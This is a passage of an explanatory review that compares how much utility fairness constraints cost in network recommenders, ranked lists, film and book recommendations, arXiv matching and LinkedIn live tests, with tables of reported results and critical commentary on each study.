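The 2023 study by Krasanakis and Papadopoulos gives the most detailed comparison at a score p-rule of 1. It used five networks, eight filters and 48 tasks. In some of the tasks, the recommender was given 10%, 30% or 50% of a community's members and had to find the rest. These tasks ran on three networks: 3,327 scientific papers linked by citations, 156 pupils at a high school, and 49,683 users of the Slovak social network Pokec. Gender was the protected attribute for the pupils and the Pokec users.

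| Filter | Unconstrained p-rule | Unconstrained AUC | Rescaling AUC | NSGFF AUC | LFPRO AUC | LFPRO p-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank 0.85, column | 0.603 | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.752 | 0.703 | 0.842 |
| PageRank 0.90, column | 0.625 | 0.756 | 0.740 | 0.751 | 0.690 | 0.864 |
| Heat kernel 1, column | 0.479 | 0.765 | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.652 | 0.776 |
| Heat kernel 3, column | 0.577 | 0.763 | 0.749 | 0.762 | 0.720 | 0.834 |
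| PageRank 0.85, symmetric | 0.588 | 0.774 | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.722 | 0.856 |
| PageRank 0.90, symmetric | 0.619 | 0.773 | 0.749 | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.884 |
| Heat kernel 1, symmetric | 0.445 | 0.774 | 0.753 | 0.766 | 0.664 | 0.763 |
| Heat kernel 3, symmetric | 0.555 | 0.774 | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.737 | 0.834 |

Rescaling lowered AUC by 0.014 to 0.024, and NSGFF lowered it by at most 0.010. LFPRO lowered it by 0.037 to 0.113 and did not reach parity for any filter. A version of locally fair PageRank reached parity with an AUC 0.002 higher than rescaling's, but it works only with column-normalised PageRank.

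With one filter, the heat kernel with t = 1 and column normalisation, NSGFF's AUC was 0.001 higher than the unconstrained AUC. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest that randomly chosen starting members can miss relevant parts of the network, and that raising the protected group's scores recovers some of them. This is plausible for a filter that puts 74% of its weight on the known members and their direct neighbours. But a gain this small could easily be noise, especially since the same heat kernel lost 0.008 with symmetric normalisation.

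NSGFF and rescaling have a p-rule of exactly 1 in every row of the 2023 results, which implies that the study calculated the p-rule over all the nodes for which the methods had set multipliers. Two years earlier, rescaling averaged only 0.68 on held-out nodes. The 2023 results therefore show how much utility is lost when parity is enforced over the whole pool, but not whether the nodes still to be recommended would have parity.

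Each network counts equally in the averages, so the network of 156 pupils has as much influence as the one of 49,683 Pokec users. An average p-rule of 0.6 could come from one network with an extreme disparity and two that already pass the four-fifths rule. The citation network may well be the extreme one, since its protected group is a research topic and the communities to find are other topics. The study also does not report AUC for each network, so an operator cannot tell how much the loss varied between them.

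### Small and large disparities

The remaining tasks had no relevant items to find. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos spread random starting values through all five networks and measured the average relative change in the scores. The random values favoured neither group, so the unconstrained p-rules were already between 0.897 and 0.934.

Rescaling changed the scores by 3.2% to 5.3% on average, about as much as the displacement formula predicts. NSGFF changed them less with all four symmetric filters (1.9% to 2.7%) and more with all four column-normalised ones (7.3% to 17.3%). Its theory covers only symmetric filters, so for the others it learns changes on a symmetric filter and carries them over, which evidently led the search to poor solutions. LFPRO was much less predictable. With the heat kernel at t = 1, it changed the scores by an average factor of 73 or more, presumably because that filter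 leaves distant nodes with scores near zero.

A test with a severe disparity spread values from the members of a single community in the citation network. The unconstrained p-rules were between 0.039 and 0.153. Rescaling changed the scores by 62% to 248% on average, and NSGFF changed them by 34% to 65%. The displacement formula gives the right shape but predicts losses about 1.7 times too high. This may be because it assumes that every node has a positive score, whereas nodes with no path to a starting member stay at zero and rescaling does not change them.

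NSGFF's advantage in this test depended on the graph's links. When the researchers removed the filter and let the neural network set the final scores directly, the changes were only slightly smaller than with rescaling. These tests had no labels to measure whether the rankings were more useful. In the community tests, which did have labels, NSGFF's AUC was at most 0.016 higher than rescaling's.

A low starting p-rule also weakens NSGFF's theoretical guarantee. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos prove that the method can find the best nearby solution if it lies within a certain distance of the original scores. Building group rescaling into the output multiplies that distance by roughly the starting p-rule, so at a p-rule of 0.05 it shrinks to about a twentieth. The solution is also further away, because the scores have to change more to reach parity. Beyond the guaranteed distance, the search may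 still succeed, or it may settle on a solution that changes the scores more than necessary.

The guaranteed distance is smaller for networks with few nodes and for filters that spread scores widely, but it is a conservative bound. It is about 30 times smaller for a heat kernel with t = 3 than for personalised PageRank with a = 0.85, yet NSGFF with symmetric normalisation performed about equally well with both filters.

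Larger networks should make good solutions easier to find, but they also make NSGFF slow. Training it takes up to a few thousand runs of the filter, and the search for the right number of layers repeats the training several times. On the citation network this took several minutes, while one run of the filter took less than 20 milliseconds. To keep the tests on Pokec manageable, Krasanakis and Papadopoulos used only the first 100,000 of the network's more than 30 million friendships, which left each user with about four links on average. Scores may spread quite differently through the full network.

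An operator with millions of users could hardly retrain NSGFF for every set of starting members. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos recommend considering rescaling in such cases because it adds almost no running time. They explain how to rescale more than two groups, but they tested only two and did not measure how much utility would be lost with more.

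## Tests on ranked lists and recommendation feeds

In the tests on networks, researchers changed scores until the groups' averages matched. Most recommenders show people a list, and researchers have enforced several different conditions on lists. One gives each group a share of the places equal to its share of the items, which is the employment ratio with a target of one. Others equalise exposure, guarantee something to every item, or require only that relevant items in each group have the same chance of appearing on the list. The eight-candidate list meets the last condition because it includes all four relevant candidates, yet its selection ratio is 0.33. The loss under one condition is therefore weak evidence about the loss under another.

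### Six job candidates and 25 news articles

Singh and Joachims tested equal exposure, exposure proportional to relevance and clicks proportional to relevance. None of these is the employment ratio.

Their first test uses the three men and three women who suit a job almost equally well. Equalising exposure between the men and women raises the exposure ratio from 0.55 to 1. It lowers DCG (the total of relevance times attention) by 0.42%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031.

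Both DCG figures come from relevances that fall in steps of 0.01 from 0.82 to 0.77. The table repeats the calculation under other conditions, both for the original six candidates and for a second case that Singh and Joachims describe, in which the women's relevances are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

| Condition | Loss of DCG, similar groups | Loss of DCG, very different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.22% | 13% |
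| Equal exposure | 0.42% | 21% |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.39% | Impossible |
| Clicks proportional to relevance | 0.42% | 16% |

When the groups are similar, the last three conditions require nearly the same ranking, so they reduce utility by nearly the same amount. When the groups differ greatly, equal exposure reduces utility the most because it still gives the women half the attention. Exposure then cannot be proportional to relevance, because the men's average relevance is 40 times the women's, but in a list of six their exposure can be at most 1.8 times the women's. Singh and Joachims suggest adding candidates from neither group, which widens the range of exposures rankings can produce.

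The loss in utility from equal exposure can come arbitrarily close to 100%. If one group consists of a single relevant candidate and the other of 99 irrelevant ones, equal exposure gives the relevant candidate the average attention across the 100 positions. This is about a fifth of what first place receives, so DCG falls by 79%. The loss would be greater with a larger second group.

Equal exposure also does not guarantee equal selection. Several mixtures of rankings tie for the best solution to the six-candidate problem. In one, a woman comes first 64% of the time, but the top three always contains two men and one woman. If an employer always interviewed the top three, the selection ratio would be 0.5, well below four-fifths, even though the exposure ratio is exactly one.

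The news test used 25 articles about people, taken from a public data set of readers' ratings. The groups were two news sources, with 15 and 10 articles, so no legally protected attribute was involved. Without a constraint, the smaller source's best article ranked fifth. Equal exposure moved it to first or second place and lowered DCG more than either of the other conditions. Making exposure proportional to relevance hardly changed the original ranking, which already came close to meeting that condition. The effect of the click condition was between those of the other two.

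Singh and Joachims used the same relevance figures to build each ranking and to judge it. A constraint could therefore never improve a list's score, because sorting by relevance gives the highest score by definition. The losses they report are correct if the relevance figures are, but the experiment doesn't show whether a constrained list would do better or worse with real employers or readers.

### Films and books from different continents

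A test on ratings withheld from training can show an improvement. In *Provider Fairness Across Continents in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Gómez, Boratto and Salamó (2022) grouped films and books by continent of production. Their film data came from MovieLens and contained a million ratings of 3,600 films by 6,040 users. They trained each recommender on the oldest 80% of each user's ratings and tested it on the most recent 20%.

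They tried two targets for each continent's share of the recommendations. One was its share of the films, which gives every continent the same average number of recommendations per film and so enforces an employment ratio of one. The other was its share of the ratings. European films are 24.7% of the collection but received only 19.5% of the ratings, while North American films are 69.4% of the collection and received 76.6%. A system that exactly met the ratings target would fail the four-fifths rule, because it would recommend the average European film 0.71 times as often as the average North American one, and the average South American film about 0.1 times as often.

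The method reduces each user's 150 highest-scored items to a list of 20. It then replaces items from over-represented continents with items from under-represented ones, starting with the swaps, across all users, that lower predicted relevance the least. A second round reorders items within the lists to adjust exposure. The table gives NDCG for the films.

| Model | Unconstrained | Target: share of ratings | Target: share of films |
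|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 0.1109 | 0.1069 | 0.1055 |
| Films that similar users liked | 0.1247 | 0.1227 | 0.1208 |
| Films similar to those the user liked | 0.1199 | 0.1177 | 0.1131 |
| Bayesian Personalized Ranking | 0.1395 | 0.1381 | 0.1334 |
| Biased matrix factorisation | 0.0588 | 0.0659 | 0.0638 |
| SVD++ | 0.0684 | 0.0753 | 0.0728 |

With Bayesian Personalized Ranking, the best of the models, the ratings target lowered NDCG by 1.0% and the film target lowered it by 4.4%. The loss more than quadrupled as Europe's target ratio rose from 0.71 to 1, although the two targets also differ for the other continents. This fits the result from the pool of 2,000 candidates, where later swaps lost more utility.

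The last two models in the table improved by 6% to 12%. Both had recommended too many European films and too few North American ones, and the constraint brought their recommendations closer to what users went on to watch. A constraint can therefore correct a model's mistakes, but this is a poor reason to use one to improve quality, since an operator could double the NDCG of either model by switching to Bayesian Personalized Ranking.

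Gómez and colleagues describe the remaining disparities as almost zero, but their detailed results are less even. The next table converts their figures into employment ratios for one model, which recommends films similar to those the user liked. Each ratio is a continent's recommendations per film under the film target, divided by North America's.

| Continent | Share of films | Ratio before | Ratio after |
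|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 24.7% | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Asia | 3.9% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Oceania | 1.4% | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Africa | 0.4% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| South America | 0.3% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For Europe and Oceania, the re-ranking raised the ratio from a severe disparity to well above the four-fifths threshold, and NDCG fell by 5.7%. Europe's ratio also rose from 0.40 to 0.95 with the model based on similar users, where NDCG fell by 3.1%, and from 0.34 to 0.92 with the list of popular films, where NDCG fell by 4.9%.

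For the other continents, the re-ranked lists still fail the rule. Asian films went from almost no recommendations to an eighth of the North American rate, African films did worse than before, and the South American films, of which there are about nine, were not recommended at all. This is probably because few of these films were among the 150 that the model supplied for each user. The measured losses therefore exclude any utility lost in finding suitable Asian or South American films.

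Exposure improved less than the number of places. For the same model, Europe's exposure ratio rose from 0.32 to 0.77, because European films had almost their full share of places but tended to occupy the lower ones. An operator who also required an exposure ratio of 0.8 would have had to make further changes, which might have reduced NDCG more.

The loss in utility also depends on the number of groups. An earlier version of the method balanced only two, items from the United States and items from the rest of the world. With Bayesian Personalized Ranking and the film target, this version lowered NDCG by 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when the method balanced six continents. Gómez and colleagues expected a severe loss from balancing more than 60 individual countries and did not attempt it.

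Relative losses were larger on the books data, which has 356,000 ratings of about 14,000 books. Under the item target, NDCG fell by 11% for the model based on similar users and by 7% for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, but did not change for biased matrix factorisation, which tied for best on this data. All the models had an NDCG of about 0.01 or less, so rounding in the fourth decimal place can shift these percentages by a point or two. Even allowing for this, it is hard to agree with Gómez and colleagues that the loss in effectiveness was negligible.

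Films may also be a fairly easy case. Users gave films from the United States an average rating of 3.56 out of 5 and films from elsewhere 3.61, so the people who watched each kind liked it about equally. People who watch foreign films probably expect to enjoy them, and other users might rate them lower. But these averages don't suggest a large gap in quality for the constraint to override. The constraint could reduce utility more on a job site where groups differ in relevant experience.

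Gómez and colleagues argue that re-ranking is the only way to control places and exposure, because a model does not know during training where an item will end up in the list. Zehlike and Castillo (2020), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, give a reason to doubt this. They trained a ranking model with a penalty for differences in the groups' average exposure. In every scenario they tested, it did better on both relevance and exposure than one method that changed the data and one that re-ranked the outputs. They tested equal exposure rather than equal selection, and compared their model with only one re-ranking method. Still, the losses from re-ranking may overstate the losses for an operator who can retrain the model.

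### Replacing men's lists with women's

In the FaiRecSys experiments, Edizel and colleagues required a minimum average error in guessing users' sex from their recommendation lists. They did not enforce the disparate impact ratio used in employment law or any constraint on exposure.

The researchers used the MovieLens film ratings and 30 million comments by 32,148 Reddit users. They hid half of the items each user had liked and gave everyone 10, 20 or 50 recommendations. They measured precision and recall, where recall is the share of a user's hidden items that the list contains.

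Nearly every user had a unique list, so this formal error was practically zero at the start. When Edizel and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard prediction model, to guess sex from the original recommendations, its average error was much higher, at 0.29 to 0.32 on the film data and 0.09 to 0.17 on Reddit. An error of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The formal measure therefore counts any set of fully personalised lists as completely revealing, even when a realistic guesser could infer much less from them.

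FaiRecSys is not allowed to change the best guess of gender for any list, and the film data have about 2.5 men for every woman. Giving a man's list to even one woman would switch the best guess to female, but a woman's list can go to two men without switching the best guess to male. The algorithm therefore changes only men's lists. To reach an average error of 0.30, it has to replace the lists of about 2,600 men, which is 60% of the men and 43% of all users.

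Precision and recall fell as the required error rose, on both data sets and at every list length. Edizel and colleagues plotted these losses without reporting the numbers. In their plots, the version of the algorithm that picks replacement lists resembling the user's own kept clearly more precision and recall than the version that replaces the same number of lists at random.

Replacing lists with similar ones also hid users' sex less well than random replacement did. On the film data, random replacement left the random forest predicting sex no better than chance once the formal error passed 0.15, when about 30% of men had new lists. With similar lists, this took a formal error above 0.30. Using similar lists seems to have preserved more quality partly by keeping the preferences that reveal a user's sex.

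The men in this test got worse recommendations so that an observer would learn less about all users. A four-fifths constraint on how often the system recommends a particular job to women and men would need far fewer changes, because the rest of a user's list could stay typical of men or women. The FaiRecSys losses are therefore a poor estimate of the loss in quality from such a constraint, and probably much too high.

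### When users want the same things

The re-ranking by continent starts with the users for whom a swap reduces predicted relevance the least. This keeps the average loss low, but it concentrates the changes on people whose preferences are weak or flexible, or whose preferences the model estimates poorly. The average NDCG figures do not show how much each of these users loses.

In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) studied the user who loses the most. They built an experimental recommender for computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. Without a constraint, on average, more than 47% of the papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of being recommended to anyone, even with as many users as papers.

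Their constraint applies to individual papers, not to groups. Each user receives one paper, and each match has the same value for the user and the paper. They divide a user's expected value by the value of that user's best match, and a paper's expected value by what it would get if every user received it. The system first computes the highest normalized value that it could guarantee to every paper. It then maximizes the lowest normalized value among users, while giving every paper at least a fraction γ of that guaranteed value.

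How much utility users lose to a fairness guarantee depends on how much their tastes differ. Suppose there are two papers, and every user values one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The most the system can guarantee both papers is half of what each could get, which requires showing each user each paper half the time. Users then expect a value of 0.5 instead of 0.9, a loss of 44%. If half the users have the opposite tastes, the system can show everyone their favourite, which gives both papers the best possible guarantee with no loss to any user.

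Greenwood and colleagues prove a general version for two types of user with exactly opposite preferences over any number of items. The worst-off user's loss is smallest when the two types are equally common and grows as the split becomes more uneven.

The same reasoning applies to group constraints, which are less demanding because they do not protect each item. Suppose a system gives each user one recommendation, groups A and B have the same number of items, and 20% of users prefer an item from B. A ratio of one requires half of the recommendations to come from B, so 30% of users receive an item they like less. A ratio of 0.8 requires 44%, so 24% do. If half the users preferred an item from B, the system could meet either target without giving anyone an item they like less.

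For the arXiv test, Greenwood and colleagues estimated the value of a match from the similarity between a new paper and the papers the user wrote before 2020. They drew samples of 200 new papers and 500 authors and calculated the best policy at 50 values of γ. The worst-off user's loss stayed fairly small until γ reached about 0.9, then rose steeply. The loss was higher when the authors in a sample came from one cluster with similar interests. Greenwood and colleagues therefore advise against imposing such a constraint separately on each part of a market, since people within one part tend to want the same things.

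The steep rise near the strictest setting resembles the results for selection ratios, but a γ of 0.8 means 80% of the best possible guarantee for the worst-off paper and is unrelated to the four-fifths rule. The values are also only estimates. Users were more likely to later cite similar papers, but similarity accounted for only about 9% of the variation in citations, and no reader saw the recommendations.

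Greenwood and colleagues also examined users about whom the system knows nothing. A natural estimate of a new user's preferences is the average of everyone else's, which makes the user look almost indifferent. Suppose that action fans value an action film at 10, a documentary at 1 and a romance at 0.5, that romance fans have the reverse preferences, and that the system must find viewers for the documentary. Showing it to a known action fan gives up a match worth 10, but a new user appears to value either of the other films at only 5.25. The system therefore loses the least estimated value by showing the documentary to new users. Each new user is actually a fan of either action or romance, and loses 90% of the value of a favourite film.

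Their theorem shows that, without the constraint, poor information about new users makes the worst-off user lose at most half of the value that good information would have provided. With the strictest constraint, the loss can come arbitrarily close to all of that value, even though the system is designed to protect the worst-off user.

In the arXiv data, Greenwood and colleagues treated a random 10% of users as new and compared the results with what accurate information would have given. The constraint made little difference to the worst-off new user, because that user already did so badly without it. The theorem describes a worst case, and this test gives no sign that it is typical. It would still be sensible for an operator to measure new users' losses separately.

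### Live tests at LinkedIn

All the tests so far used old records or estimated values to evaluate new lists. Such records are biased by the previous recommender. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking* (2019) describes a way to avoid this bias by showing some items at random and measuring the response.

*Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020) reports a live test on the LinkedIn feature that suggests people to connect with. The groups were based on how often members use the site, not on sex or race. Frequent members supply most of the training data, and a model that favours them leads to even more data about them.

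The test's main condition was equal opportunity, which requires suitable candidates from both groups to have the same distribution of scores. A candidate counts as suitable if the user would respond to them when they are ranked first. The test did not enforce equal selection, and this condition allows selection rates to differ as much as the groups' shares of suitable candidates do. If 40% of one group and 50% of the other were suitable and a perfect model selected exactly those people, the selection ratio would be 0.8.

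The method replaces each score with its percentile among the scores of people in the same group who received an invitation. People low on a list receive fewer invitations because fewer users see them, so the method gives more weight to the invitations they do receive. Nandy and colleagues learned the percentiles from two weeks of data and applied them to the top 100 candidates for each user. A second method enforced the stricter condition of equalised odds, which also requires equal score distributions among unsuitable candidates.

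| Change in the live test | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent to infrequent members | +5.72% | +2.77% |
| Invitations accepted by infrequent members | +4.85% | +2.26% |
| Either measure for frequent members | No significant change | No significant change |

Nandy and colleagues conclude that the recommendations improved overall. This is encouraging because a list has limited places, so a gain for one group might have meant a loss for the other. The gain for infrequent members suggests that the old model had underrated people whom users were glad to invite, which a test on old records could easily have missed.

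The conclusion depends on how small a loss the test could detect among frequent members, and Nandy and colleagues give no margin of error. If frequent members received 90% of all invitations, for example, a drop of only 0.64% in their invitations would cancel a gain of 5.72% for everyone else. Infrequent members' acceptances rose slightly less than their invitations, so the share they accepted fell by about 0.8%. That could be chance, or the additional matches could have been slightly weaker.

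They also simulated 50,000 items in two groups, with scores that gave one group a large bonus unrelated to quality. The share of positive responses rose steadily as they moved from the original scores to the equal-opportunity scores. They call this gain surprising, but removing such an error should improve a ranking. The simulation confirms that a constraint can help when a model is biased, but it doesn't measure how often real models are biased in this way.

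Of LinkedIn's tests, the one in its candidate search for recruiters was closest to the employment ratio. Geyik and colleagues set each sex's target share of the list equal to its share of the qualified candidates, which amounts to equal selection rates, and used quotas to enforce it. In a live comparison, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled. They found no significant change in business measures such as the number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered favourably.

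This is direct evidence that a busy hiring platform can bring selection rates close together without a visible drop in use. The setting probably helped. Recruiters searched a very large pool, so the quotas could usually replace one strong candidate with another who scored almost as high. The search criteria defined who was qualified, so the constraint never had to promote someone who failed them. The business measures also record whom recruiters wanted to contact and who wrote back. Recruiters may contact just as many people from a slightly weaker list, and employers can take months to learn whether their hires were good.
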